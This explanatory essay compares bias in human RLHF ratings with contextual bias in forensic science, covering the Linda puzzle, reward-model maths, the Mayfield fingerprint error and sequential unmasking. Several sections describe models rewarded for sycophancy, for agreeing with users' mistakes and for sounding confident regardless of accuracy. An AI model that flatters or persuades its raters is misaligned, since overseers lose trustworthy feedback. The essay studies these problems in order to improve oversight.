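# Protecting human raters from contextual bias and from persuasion by the AI model they judge

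## How human ratings train a model, and how a rating goes wrong

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare a model's outputs. Developers also use these ratings to evaluate models. The ratings can be consistently biased, either because something on the screen that is irrelevant to quality sways the raters or because the model has become good at sounding right. Forensic science has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Fingerprint and DNA examiners can read the same evidence differently once they have heard about the case, so the field developed procedures that control what an examiner sees and when. Unlike a fingerprint, a model in training adapts to the people who judge it, and that difference largely determines how much of the forensic approach carries over to AI.

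In one example of a rating task, a rater reads a short description of Linda, a bright and outspoken single woman of 31 who studied philosophy and, as a student, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The question is whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The model has produced two answers. Answer A is "bank teller". Answer B is "bank teller and feminist", followed by a fluent paragraph about how well activism fits her past. The rater has no training in probability and does not know which answer is right, but has to choose one.

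Most people choose B, but the narrower description cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the puzzle in 1983, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate how faulty ratings get into a model. The click on B enters the training data as evidence that B was the better answer, and nothing in the record marks it as a mistake.

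### From clicks to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that score highly with a reward model, which predicts human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard process, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters choose between them. Developers then fit the reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

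People don't read most of the answers in that last step. The raters' habits affect the finished model only through the reward model's predictions of which answers they would have chosen. Developers usually repeat the whole process several times, because the model's answers change and the old comparisons no longer cover the new ones. Meta collected the comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

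AI models now supply much of this feedback too. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-made preferences work about as well as human ones, but that the leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed at the limit of what models can do, and to establish the right answer. A smaller contract for human comparisons runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000.

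### The choice formula

To learn from clicks, the reward model needs an assumption about how a rater's choice relates to the quality of the answers. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

The left side is the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B. The rewards r_A and r_B measure how good each answer is by the rater's own underlying standard. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β, which is zero or larger, measures how consistently the rater picks the answer with the higher reward. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the rater picks A 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and more than 99% when β = 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same two extremes, with the rater choosing purely at random when β is low and always identifying the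 better option when it is high.

Most practical systems set β to 1, and Lambert's version leaves it out. Training then minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. If the reward model scores the chosen answer two units higher than the rejected one, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the total. If it scores the chosen answer two units lower, the comparison adds about 2.13, and training adjusts the scores to close the gap. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a harsh rater who marks everything down by the same amount does no damage.

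The formula can account for careless raters but not misled ones. Whenever r_A is larger than r_B, any β above zero gives A better than even odds. Yet most people shown the Linda puzzle choose the wrong answer, B, and no value of β reproduces that. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) illustrates the problem with simulated people whose built-in biases keep them from matching the formula at any β above zero. The reward model can fit the clicks only by giving B the higher reward.

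### Noise averages out and bias does not

Raters sometimes click the wrong button or lose concentration. These mistakes add random noise, which averages out as ratings accumulate. If two answers are equally good, raters should split evenly between them. With 100 ratings, the observed split will typically miss 50% by about five points, and with 10,000 it will miss by about half a point.

If one answer's confident tone wins over three extra raters in every hundred, the split settles at 53% instead of 50%. This bias is systematic, so collecting 10,000 ratings only makes the developer surer of 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow a shift of this size through training. In their example, a fifth of the ratings come from people under sustained stress whose choices have moved by 15 percentage points, which shifts the overall split by three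 points. The reward model turns a move from 0.50 to 0.53 into a reward gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, that is a factor of 3.3. All of these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the shift in real RLHF data, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present theirs as a hypothesis to test.

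They also calculate that a large workforce can provide much less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. When they are, agreement among raters is weak evidence that the raters are right.

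Horter and colleagues tested the difference between noise and bias experimentally, though with simulated raters and a small model of seven billion parameters. Each training pair held a correct answer and an answer that showed a known cognitive bias. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. When the simulated raters favoured each kind of answer equally often, so that the labels carried no information about which was right, the model answered 47.9% correctly after training. When they favoured the biased answer three times out of four, it answered only 1.8% correctly. This is far below the 25% of cases in which the raters favoured the correct answer, because optimisation made a majority preference nearly universal. A 75% error rate across all questions is much higher than one would expect from ordinary rating work, but it is conceivable for questions like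 Linda's.

Other simulations fit this only in part. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models coped well with random labels. On a standard test where guessing gives about 0.5, they scored 0.80 with a quarter of the labels random and 0.72 with three quarters random. A systematic shift in the ratings also hardly hurt them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), by contrast, systems that learned to predict human scores held up reasonably well against random noise but did worse when simulated annotators consistently scored up to two points too high or too low. They did worse still when annotators compressed their scores into a narrower range.

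These results most likely differ because some rating errors affect all answers equally and others depend on a feature of the answer. A uniform shift mostly cancels out when answers are compared, but a reward model can learn a shift that follows a feature. Many features can sway raters. Lambert lists length, formatting and the opening words of an answer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the preference for a fluent wrong answer in its table of common errors in preference data.

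Real ratings also provide evidence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They then removed the least consistent annotators from two existing datasets. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since removing any annotator can change a narrow majority. But the inconsistency also leaned in one direction, which random error would not do.

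The bias also appears in finished reward models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average, so the training signal favoured the error.

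### Three ways a rater is led astray

Contextual bias is a systematic shift in a judgment caused by information that should not affect it. If a label above answer B names a model that the rater has heard is the best on the market, the rater clicks on B a little more often, even though the label has no bearing on Linda's career. Forensic scientists call such a label task-irrelevant information, meaning that a judge does not need it to reach the conclusion asked for. The order of the answers and the wording can have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat a rating as dependent on the rater's knowledge and exhaustion and on what the interface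 makes available. Developers have limited control over the rater's exhaustion but complete control over the label.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. A rater who has decided from the description that Linda must be an activist will accept answer B's paragraph without checking it and search answer A for a mistake. Removing labels from the screen would not help here, because all the evidence is relevant and the rater weighs it unevenly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the problem should be worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because someone who put a misconception into the question will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

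Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Suppose an AI assistant beside the two answers displays the verdict "B is correct", and the rater clicks on B without considering that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The verdict is harder to deal with than the label, because a good assistant is right most of the time and a rater who ignored it altogether would make more mistakes. Even without an assistant, the interface has to show the machine answer that the rater is judging.

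### Sensitivity and criterion

Often a rater sees a single answer and has to accept or reject it. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct, is the most important number for safety. It is ambiguous on its own, because a high rate can come from a rater who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones or from one who can but accepts answers too readily.

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a judge tells right from wrong:

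d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. The criterion measures how readily the judge says "right". It is the negative of the average of the same two z values, and a lower number means a more lenient judge.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion |
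|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rater | 69% | 31% | about 1.0 | 0 |
| More lenient rater | 84% | 50% | about 1.0 | about −0.5 |

The two raters are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ only in their threshold, but a developer who looked at accuracy could easily be misled. If each rater judges 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, the lenient rater judges 806 correctly and the stricter one 690. The lenient rater looks much better, but lets through 50 wrong answers compared with the stricter rater's 31.

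Telling the lenient rater to be more suspicious may reduce false positives from 50% to 31%. But if the share of right answers accepted also drops from 84% to 69%, the rater has not become better at finding errors. Any test of a measure meant to protect raters has to report both figures to show whether it improved their judgment or only made them stricter.

### Judges who know less than the model

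Any rater can follow the solution to the Linda puzzle once someone explains it, but that isn't true of much of what models now produce. Casper and colleagues report a study in which people checked a model's summaries of passages and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise models that know more than they do. These methods usually break a judgment that people cannot make into ones they can.

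In one such method, debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that the judge does not need to find the flaw in a wrong answer, because the opposing debater has a strong incentive to point it out.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers mainly use it as a comparison with debate, to find out what the opponent contributes. The experimenter can assign the answer, which may be right or wrong. In "open" consultancy, the AI chooses the answer, which is closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot.

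The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made the weaknesses of such judges part of the research agenda of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes the problem under the heading "systematic human error". Human raters state preferences about a model's outputs, with or without a level of confidence, and developers use these preferences to align the model. Someone could in theory establish how good the outputs are, even if nobody can see it straight away. AISI assumes that the model has more expertise on the task than the raters and any other AI systems that may help them. It asks how developers can still end up with a model whose outputs are good rather than bad.

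The condition about quality excludes a lot of ordinary rating work. In an example from Lambert's book, two chatbots each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and there is no fact about which poem is better. AISI's problem covers the Linda case but not the goldfish poems. The assumption about expertise also doesn't hold for every rating, since a chemist may well know more than the model about a given reaction. It describes the hard case, where nobody in the process can simply look up the answer or knows enough to overrule the model.

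Some of the remedies that AISI wants researchers to study work better against noise than against bias. Pooling ratings from a hundred people with no training in probability would only make answer B more certain to win. Weighting ratings by confidence helps if mistaken raters are less sure of themselves, but people who get the Linda puzzle wrong are often quite sure. AISI also asks whether people who don't understand a subject can judge an AI expert by tone, confidence and crispness, as they sometimes judge a human one. These cues may carry some information at first. But RLHF rewards a model for whatever its raters find trustworthy, so a cue that wins approval regardless of accuracy becomes less informative as training continues.

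## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the experiments on forensic examiners

A fingerprint examiner's job resembles a rater's. The examiner compares two things and reports a judgment, which other people act on because they cannot easily check it themselves. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recalled that many examiners used to claim absolute certainty, and an error rate of zero for their whole discipline. The Mayfield case made that claim very hard to defend. It is also unusually informative because the true source of the print was found within weeks, and investigators could then check the FBI's reading of the print feature by feature.

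### The print on the bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. The Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven features on one of the prints and ran a computer search, which returned 20 candidates from the FBI's criminal file. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Green compared the two prints side by side and concluded on 19 March that the print from the bag was Mayfield's. A second examiner and a unit chief, who both knew Green's conclusion, agreed with it.

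The FBI put Mayfield under round-the-clock surveillance. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and on 19 May an independent expert working for the court agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield a day later, and the FBI apologised.

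The Inspector General found that when the examiners made the match, they did not know that Mayfield is a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Prejudice over those facts therefore did not produce the match.

### Reading the suspect's print back into the trace

Examiners look for points where a ridge in the skin ends or splits in two. They are supposed to analyse the trace evidence (here the print from the bag) before they compare it with the reference material (here Mayfield's prints from the files). Green had marked his seven points on the trace before he saw Mayfield's print. After the comparison he changed five of them, and each change brought his reading of the trace closer to Mayfield's print. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* checked both versions against Daoud's fingerprint and found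 that Green's original reading had been right for four of the five.

Green eventually charted 15 points that the trace and Mayfield's print had in common. Ten of them also fitted Daoud, because the two men's prints were unusually alike. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred spots where the trace alone gave little or no reason to see a feature. The investigators called Green's reasoning circular because the ten real similarities persuaded him that he was probably looking at the right man, that belief helped him to see five more, and he then counted those five as further evidence.

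The same thing happened with much smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. Green did not look for usable ones in the trace until he had started comparing it with Mayfield's print, and none of those he relied on corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. The unit chief found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but they were missing from another print of Mayfield's finger made on the same day. The whole upper left part of the trace did not fit Mayfield's print, and the examiners put this down to a separate touch, possibly by somebody else.

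Green told the investigators that he routinely ignored his first marking of a print once he began comparing. FBI rules did not forbid this or require him to write down what he had seen before comparing. Investigators could show which way his reading had shifted only because the computer search had required seven marks. The Inspector General recommended requiring examiners to record what they see in a print before comparing it. Such a record is also the core of sequential unmasking, the subject of the next section.

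The investigators also listed the resemblance between the two fingers as a major cause of the error, separate from bias. They found no earlier report of more than eight or nine points agreeing in prints from different people, so the ten that agreed here might have fooled a careful examiner. The five imaginary points took Green's count past 12. With fewer than 12, he would have needed a supervisor's written approval, but that supervisor would probably have been the unit chief, who agreed with him anyway.

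Reviewers also disagreed somewhat about the causes. Several members of an international panel of fingerprint experts, which met for two days in June 2004, blamed the pressure of a famous case and the examiners' faith in the computer. The Inspector General, who had more time and more documents, rejected both explanations because the same examiners had failed to identify most of the other Madrid prints under the same pressure and with the same computer.

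By the time of the Spanish objection, however, the examiners had learned two irrelevant facts, Mayfield's religion and who his client was. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have taken a more sceptical second look if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing machine advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider. Hiding information could have helped with this second mistake, because examiners don't need to know a suspect's religion. It could not have helped with the first, because they can't compare fingerprints without seeing the suspect's.

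### Examiners who contradicted themselves

One case cannot show how often this happens. The psychologist Itiel Dror wanted to know whether hearing a different story about prints they had already matched would change examiners' minds. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was so sure it would not that he urged Dror not to waste his time.

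*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested within the following year but did not know when. Each received a pair of prints from a real case that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs were matches. A colleague told each examiner that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, then asked for a judgment based on the prints alone. One examiner again called the pair a match, three called it a definite non-match, and the fifth found too little information to decide.

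The study had no control group, so some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency, but that is unlikely to explain four out of five. Examiners who judge the same pair twice without any story repeat about 89% of their matches, and most of the decisions they change become "inconclusive". If each of the five examiners had an 11% chance of changing a match, four or more would do so in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. A bigger limitation is that the story was about as strong as possible. Examiners were told that the prints came from the most embarrassing case their profession had known and that the right answer was "no match".

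*Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) used milder and more realistic stories, such as a confession. Six examiners each re-judged eight pairs from their own past cases, half of them former matches and half former exclusions. They changed their decision in six of the 48 trials, and only two examiners were fully consistent. The Scotsman reported that four of each examiner's eight pairs came with a false story, which makes 24 trials with a story and 24 without.

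Researchers often repeat a figure from this experiment. Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), for instance, reports that examiners changed 17% of their judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. That 17% is four of 24 judgments. The other two changes must have come from the 24 control trials, where the rate was 8%. If six changes fell at random across the 48 trials, four or more would land in the trials with a confession or an alibi about a third of the time. The result is in the expected direction, but on its own it is very weak evidence of bias and better evidence that experienced examiners sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments.

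In 2011, Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian tested whether context also biases DNA analysis. When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst has to judge which parts of the mixture could have come from a given suspect. The study used a mixture from a real gang rape case in which one man had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others. The original analysts, who knew this, concluded that one of the men he had accused could not be ruled out as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the plea bargain or the testimony. Twelve ruled the man out, four called the result inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

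Stewart and Kukucka treat this as a case where knowing about the plea bargain changed analysts' opinions, and it may well be. But no analyst interpreted the mixture both with and without that knowledge. The 17 also disagreed with one another, though none of them knew about the case, so at least part of the gap could be ordinary disagreement about a difficult sample.

The case for contextual bias therefore depends on many small studies agreeing. *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019), a systematic review, covers 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven dealt with fingerprints, and the other 13 disciplines had one to three studies each. In 22 of the 29, the participants included working examiners or trainees. Nine tested the effect of information about the suspect or the crime, and the rest of the evidence concerned factors such as how examiners receive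 samples and whether they know an earlier verdict. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 too flawed to provide useful evidence. They both worked for the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and so had a stake in the subject. Even so, the findings span enough disciplines that fingerprint examiners are unlikely to be a special case, though they do not give a reliable estimate of how large the effect is in any one discipline.

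### Random labels beside a face

Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment was larger, with 149 American adults recruited online. The participants acted as police staff using facial recognition software. They saw a surveillance camera picture of a robber and three candidates the software had supposedly found, rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, and then picked one or answered "none of them". Each participant did this twice, once with a confidence score from the software beside each candidate and once with a biographical detail. Stewart and Kukucka had assigned the scores and details at random.

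| Random label | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores clearly changed how similar the faces looked to people, but had no effect on whom they picked. The criminal record had a weaker effect on the similarity ratings, where the overall difference just missed statistical significance. But it strongly affected the final choice, with people picking the man with past convictions about twice as often as either of the others.

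It is not clear why the two labels had different effects. All the faces in the task with scores were white, and all those in the task with biographies were black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart. A story may also be more persuasive than a number. The participants were also not very attentive. Only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen, and some may have noticed that a man had been in prison without noticing that this gave him an alibi.

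Professional examiners seem to be influenced by a computer's ranking. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which Dror and other colleagues shuffled the candidate lists from real fingerprint searches. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

All of Stewart and Kukucka's candidates were presumably innocent, so every identification was a mistake and the experiment could not measure sensitivity. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) included true matches in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. They showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a picture of a face, and sometimes told them in advance whether the two matched. When the faces matched, being told so made people more accurate, faster and more confident. One would expect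 this if the hint lowered their criterion for saying "match", since people who say it more readily will be right more often when the match is real.

### Dror's eight sources of bias

In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Dror identifies eight sources of such errors and groups them by whether they come from the case, the person or human nature.

| Group | Source | Forensic example |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The evidence itself | The horror of a child abuse case colours an examiner's observations |
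| The case | Reference material | An analyst who knows the suspect's DNA profile reads a mixture so that it fits |
| The case | Contextual information | A fingerprint examiner learns of the suspect's criminal record |
| The person | Base rates from past work | A pathologist who has seen many homicides by mothers' boyfriends reads the same injuries differently when a boyfriend was the carer |
| The person | Organisational factors | An expert witness leans towards the side that is paying |
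| The person | Training and education | Police trained to presume guilt press a suspect into a false confession |
| The person | Personal factors | An examiner who was abused as a child works on an abuse case |
| Human nature | The way the brain works | An investigator searching for one kind of trace overlooks another in plain view |

*Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes the last source as the mental shortcuts that everyone uses to save effort. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Twenty of 24 experienced radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, although most of them had looked straight at it.

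The list organises the problem but is not evidence that all eight sources matter equally. Contextual information has been studied in the most experiments and is the easiest to remove. It is also common; Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. Reference material, which misled Green, has to stay, so a laboratory can only control when the examiner sees it. Removing information from the case file does not remove the influence of an examiner's memories or employer.

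### Expertise, willpower and awareness

Dror argues that bias does not come from bad character or incompetence, and the Mayfield case supports this, since the Inspector General found no intentional misconduct. He also argues that three common protections against bias do not work.

Many examiners believe that experience protects them from bias. Dror thinks it may make them more biased, because experts have stronger expectations and have learned to attend selectively. The evidence gives some support to the view that experience doesn't protect examiners, but it doesn't show that experts are more biased than other people. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared experts with novices. In that study, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. Curley and colleagues found that people who were better at recognising faces were no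 less biased, but only one of their participants was good enough to count as a "super-recogniser".

Expertise improves accuracy. *Dusting for Fingerprints*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a test in which experts correctly matched about 92% of pairs from the same person and wrongly matched only 0.68% of similar-looking pairs from different people. In the terms of the previous section, that is a d′ of about 3.9 with a strict criterion of about 0.5. Examiners this accurate will face fewer pairs that are uncertain enough for a story about the case to change their decision. The accurate version of Dror's claim is that expertise improves sensitivity but does not stop irrelevant information from moving the criterion.

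Trying to ignore biasing information has a worse record. The five examiners who heard the Madrid story were explicitly told to ignore it, but four changed their decisions anyway. Curley and colleagues cite a similar finding from face matching, where people followed made-up computer verdicts despite being asked to disregard them. Neither result shows that trying is useless, which would require a comparison with people who had no such instruction. Dror now writes that trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it, but he bases this on general psychology, not a test with examiners. In 2006 he and his colleagues were more hopeful. They took the one examiner whose decision did not change as proof that greater objectivity was possible, and recommended better selection and training alongside better procedures.

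Awareness is the least tested of the three. Dror argues that these biases mostly work outside consciousness, and that people notice them more easily in others than in themselves. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017) surveyed examiners around the world because some seemed to think blind testing unnecessary. But examiners' belief that they are immune doesn't show how biased they are. Stewart and Kukucka followed standard practice and excluded the seven participants who guessed what the experiment was about, so their results don't show whether knowing about the bias would have helped. The best evidence again comes from the five examiners, who knew exactly which piece of information they were supposed to disregard.

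### When the risk is highest

Irrelevant information has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. Stewart and Kukucka list studies in which it affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, distorted bite marks more than clear ones, and inconclusive lie detector charts more than conclusive ones. In earlier work by Dror's group, emotional stories made students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were unclear. The likely reason, according to Udo and colleagues, is that the brain uses expectations to fill in weak or noisy signals. The Madrid print fits this pattern, since the FBI unit chief who later identified it as Daoud's rated its quality at two or three out of ten.

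Large databases add to the danger because a computer that searches tens of millions of people's prints for the closest resemblance will find the innocent people whose prints are hardest to tell from the culprit's. A member of the international panel told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct identifications came from such searches over the same period, but they do suggest that a selection process can produce difficult cases without anyone intending it. Training a model on human approval is also a selection process, and a later section considers what it selects for.

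### The dispute over context

The obvious objection to the experiments is that they were small. In the study by Dror and colleagues, four of five examiners changed their conclusions. The paper argues that if ten times as many had been tested and nobody else had changed, about 10% would still have been susceptible (the exact figure is 8%). That rate would be alarming in a system that sends people to prison. But it would apply to one extreme story, and a laboratory could learn little from it about the effect of an ordinary case file.

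Other critics argue that context makes forensic work better. In 2022, 16 forensic scientists from six countries published the Sydney Declaration, which describes their field as in crisis partly because laboratory specialists analyse traces with no knowledge of the crime. Some of them illustrate the argument with a case recounted in the science magazine Undark. A prisoner in hospital shot the officer guarding him and pleaded self-defence. The police found nothing at the scene to contradict him, but a forensic scientist re-examined it and showed that he had planned the killing.

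The simplest version of this argument is that an examiner who knows more is right more often, and defenders of blinding have a good answer to it. Stewart and Kukucka point out that a court wants the examiner's opinion of the print and already has the other evidence. Suppose a suspect has confessed, and an examiner who knows this calls an unclear print a match. Even if the suspect is guilty, the jury will treat the confession and the match as two independent pieces of evidence, although the second partly repeats the first.

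The answer works less well for decisions about where to look. In a Scottish case from 2017, a ballistics specialist working with DNA and fingerprint experts took a gun apart and found blood inside it. Examiners had previously swabbed only the surface. Dror calls the choice between context and blinding a false one. He would let scientists with full knowledge of the case examine the scene and choose what to collect, then give different people in the laboratory only the information they need, in a fixed order. A co-author of the declaration replied that nobody had worked out what this would cost. Someone who has read the whole file would also have to decide what each analyst needs to know.

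## How sequential unmasking works

Sequential unmasking requires an examiner to analyse the trace evidence and record the result before seeing the reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile. Laboratories use it to stop examiners from finding features in the trace because they have seen them in the reference material, as the FBI's examiner did in the Mayfield case. Eleven forensic scientists and academics, including the biologist Dan Krane, proposed the procedure for DNA evidence in a 2008 letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. Forensic Bioinformatics' *Sequential Unmasking* reprints the letter with two critics' objections and the replies.

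### One DNA comparison from start to finish

Forensic DNA analysts examine places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. Each version is an allele, named by its number of repeats. Everyone has two alleles at each place, one from each parent, and each allele appears as a peak on the chart. Suppose a sample from a sexual assault shows clear peaks at 11, 13 and 14, and a faint one at 16 that could be a real allele or noise.

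Under the procedure Krane and colleagues proposed, the analyst starts with this chart alone and decides which alleles are present, how many people contributed to the sample, and how likely it is that the test missed an allele. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include a person as a possible contributor and which would exclude them.

The analyst next looks at the victim's profile, because everyone expects her DNA to be in the sample. She has 11 and 14, so the 13 must have come from the other contributor, as must the 16 if it is real. The analyst again records which alleles that person could have, and calculates what share of people would fit. If 10% of the alleles in the population at this place are 13s and 5% are 16s, about 1% of people have both (2 × 0.10 × 0.05). If the 16 is noise and the test may have missed the other contributor's second allele, anyone with a 13 could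 have contributed, which is 19% of people (1 − 0.90²). The analyst looks at the suspect's profile only after recording these figures.

An analyst who saw the suspect's profile first could read the same chart as fitting either of two different men. If the suspect had 13 and 16, the faint peak would look real, and the analyst would report a match that only 1% of people share. If he had 13 and 17, the faint peak would look like noise and the 17 like an allele that the test had missed, so he too would remain a possible contributor. An analyst who recorded the 16 as real before seeing the profile must exclude the second man, while one who recorded it as noise can include either man but has to report the much weaker figure of 19%. A real test combines many such places, so the analyst has many such choices to make.

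Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already work this way when they have a sample but no suspect and search a database for a match. In *Implementing Sequential Unmasking Procedures*, Inman, Krane and colleagues (2009) recommended the same order for forensic tests in general. A fingerprint examiner, for example, would mark the ridge features on the trace before seeing the suspect's print. According to Dror, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because the Inspector General had found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

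The analyst can still change the first reading after seeing the suspect's profile. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) explain in *Context Management Toolbox* that sequential unmasking allows any number of changes as long as the analyst documents them. An analyst could relabel the 16 as noise, but the file would show that the change came after the analyst saw the suspect's 17.

### Limits on later changes

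Seven researchers, including four who had signed the 2008 letter, wrote the 2015 letter. They had come to think that documentation was not enough, because recording a biased change reveals the bias but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes either, since a reference sample can draw an examiner's attention to a real oversight. Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is their compromise. The examiner still analyses the trace first, but also records a level of confidence in each judgment, and the laboratory limits what the examiner may change later.

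Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the whole analysis, or let examiners add features to the first analysis but not remove any. In the Mayfield case, the examiner altered five of his seven original points and ended up with 15, so he must have added at least eight. A tight cap would have stopped him, but a ban on deletions alone would have allowed all the additions.

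The third option makes the rules for revising a judgment depend on how confident the examiner was in it. Examiners could rate their confidence with a number or a colour, with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. Someone who marked a feature red can easily justify revising it. If an examiner wants to reverse a green judgment, the laboratory could forbid the change or ask a second examiner to review it without knowing the first one's conclusion. Examiners need to record their confidence before they see the suspect's print, because an examiner who has seen it and wants to drop a feature may sincerely remember having doubted that feature all along.

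Laboratories can also use confidence ratings to identify difficult traces early. If an examiner is unsure about most of a trace, the laboratory could have several people analyse it independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference sample. This would also make it harder for an examiner to get round the rules limiting later changes by marking everything as uncertain. The letter contains no recommended cap or definition of high confidence, so each laboratory has to choose its own.

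### Information to withhold and information to delay

Blinding means a fingerprint examiner never learns information the comparison doesn't require, such as a suspect's confession. The examiner does need the suspect's print, so sequential unmasking withholds it only until the examiner has recorded what the print from the crime scene shows.

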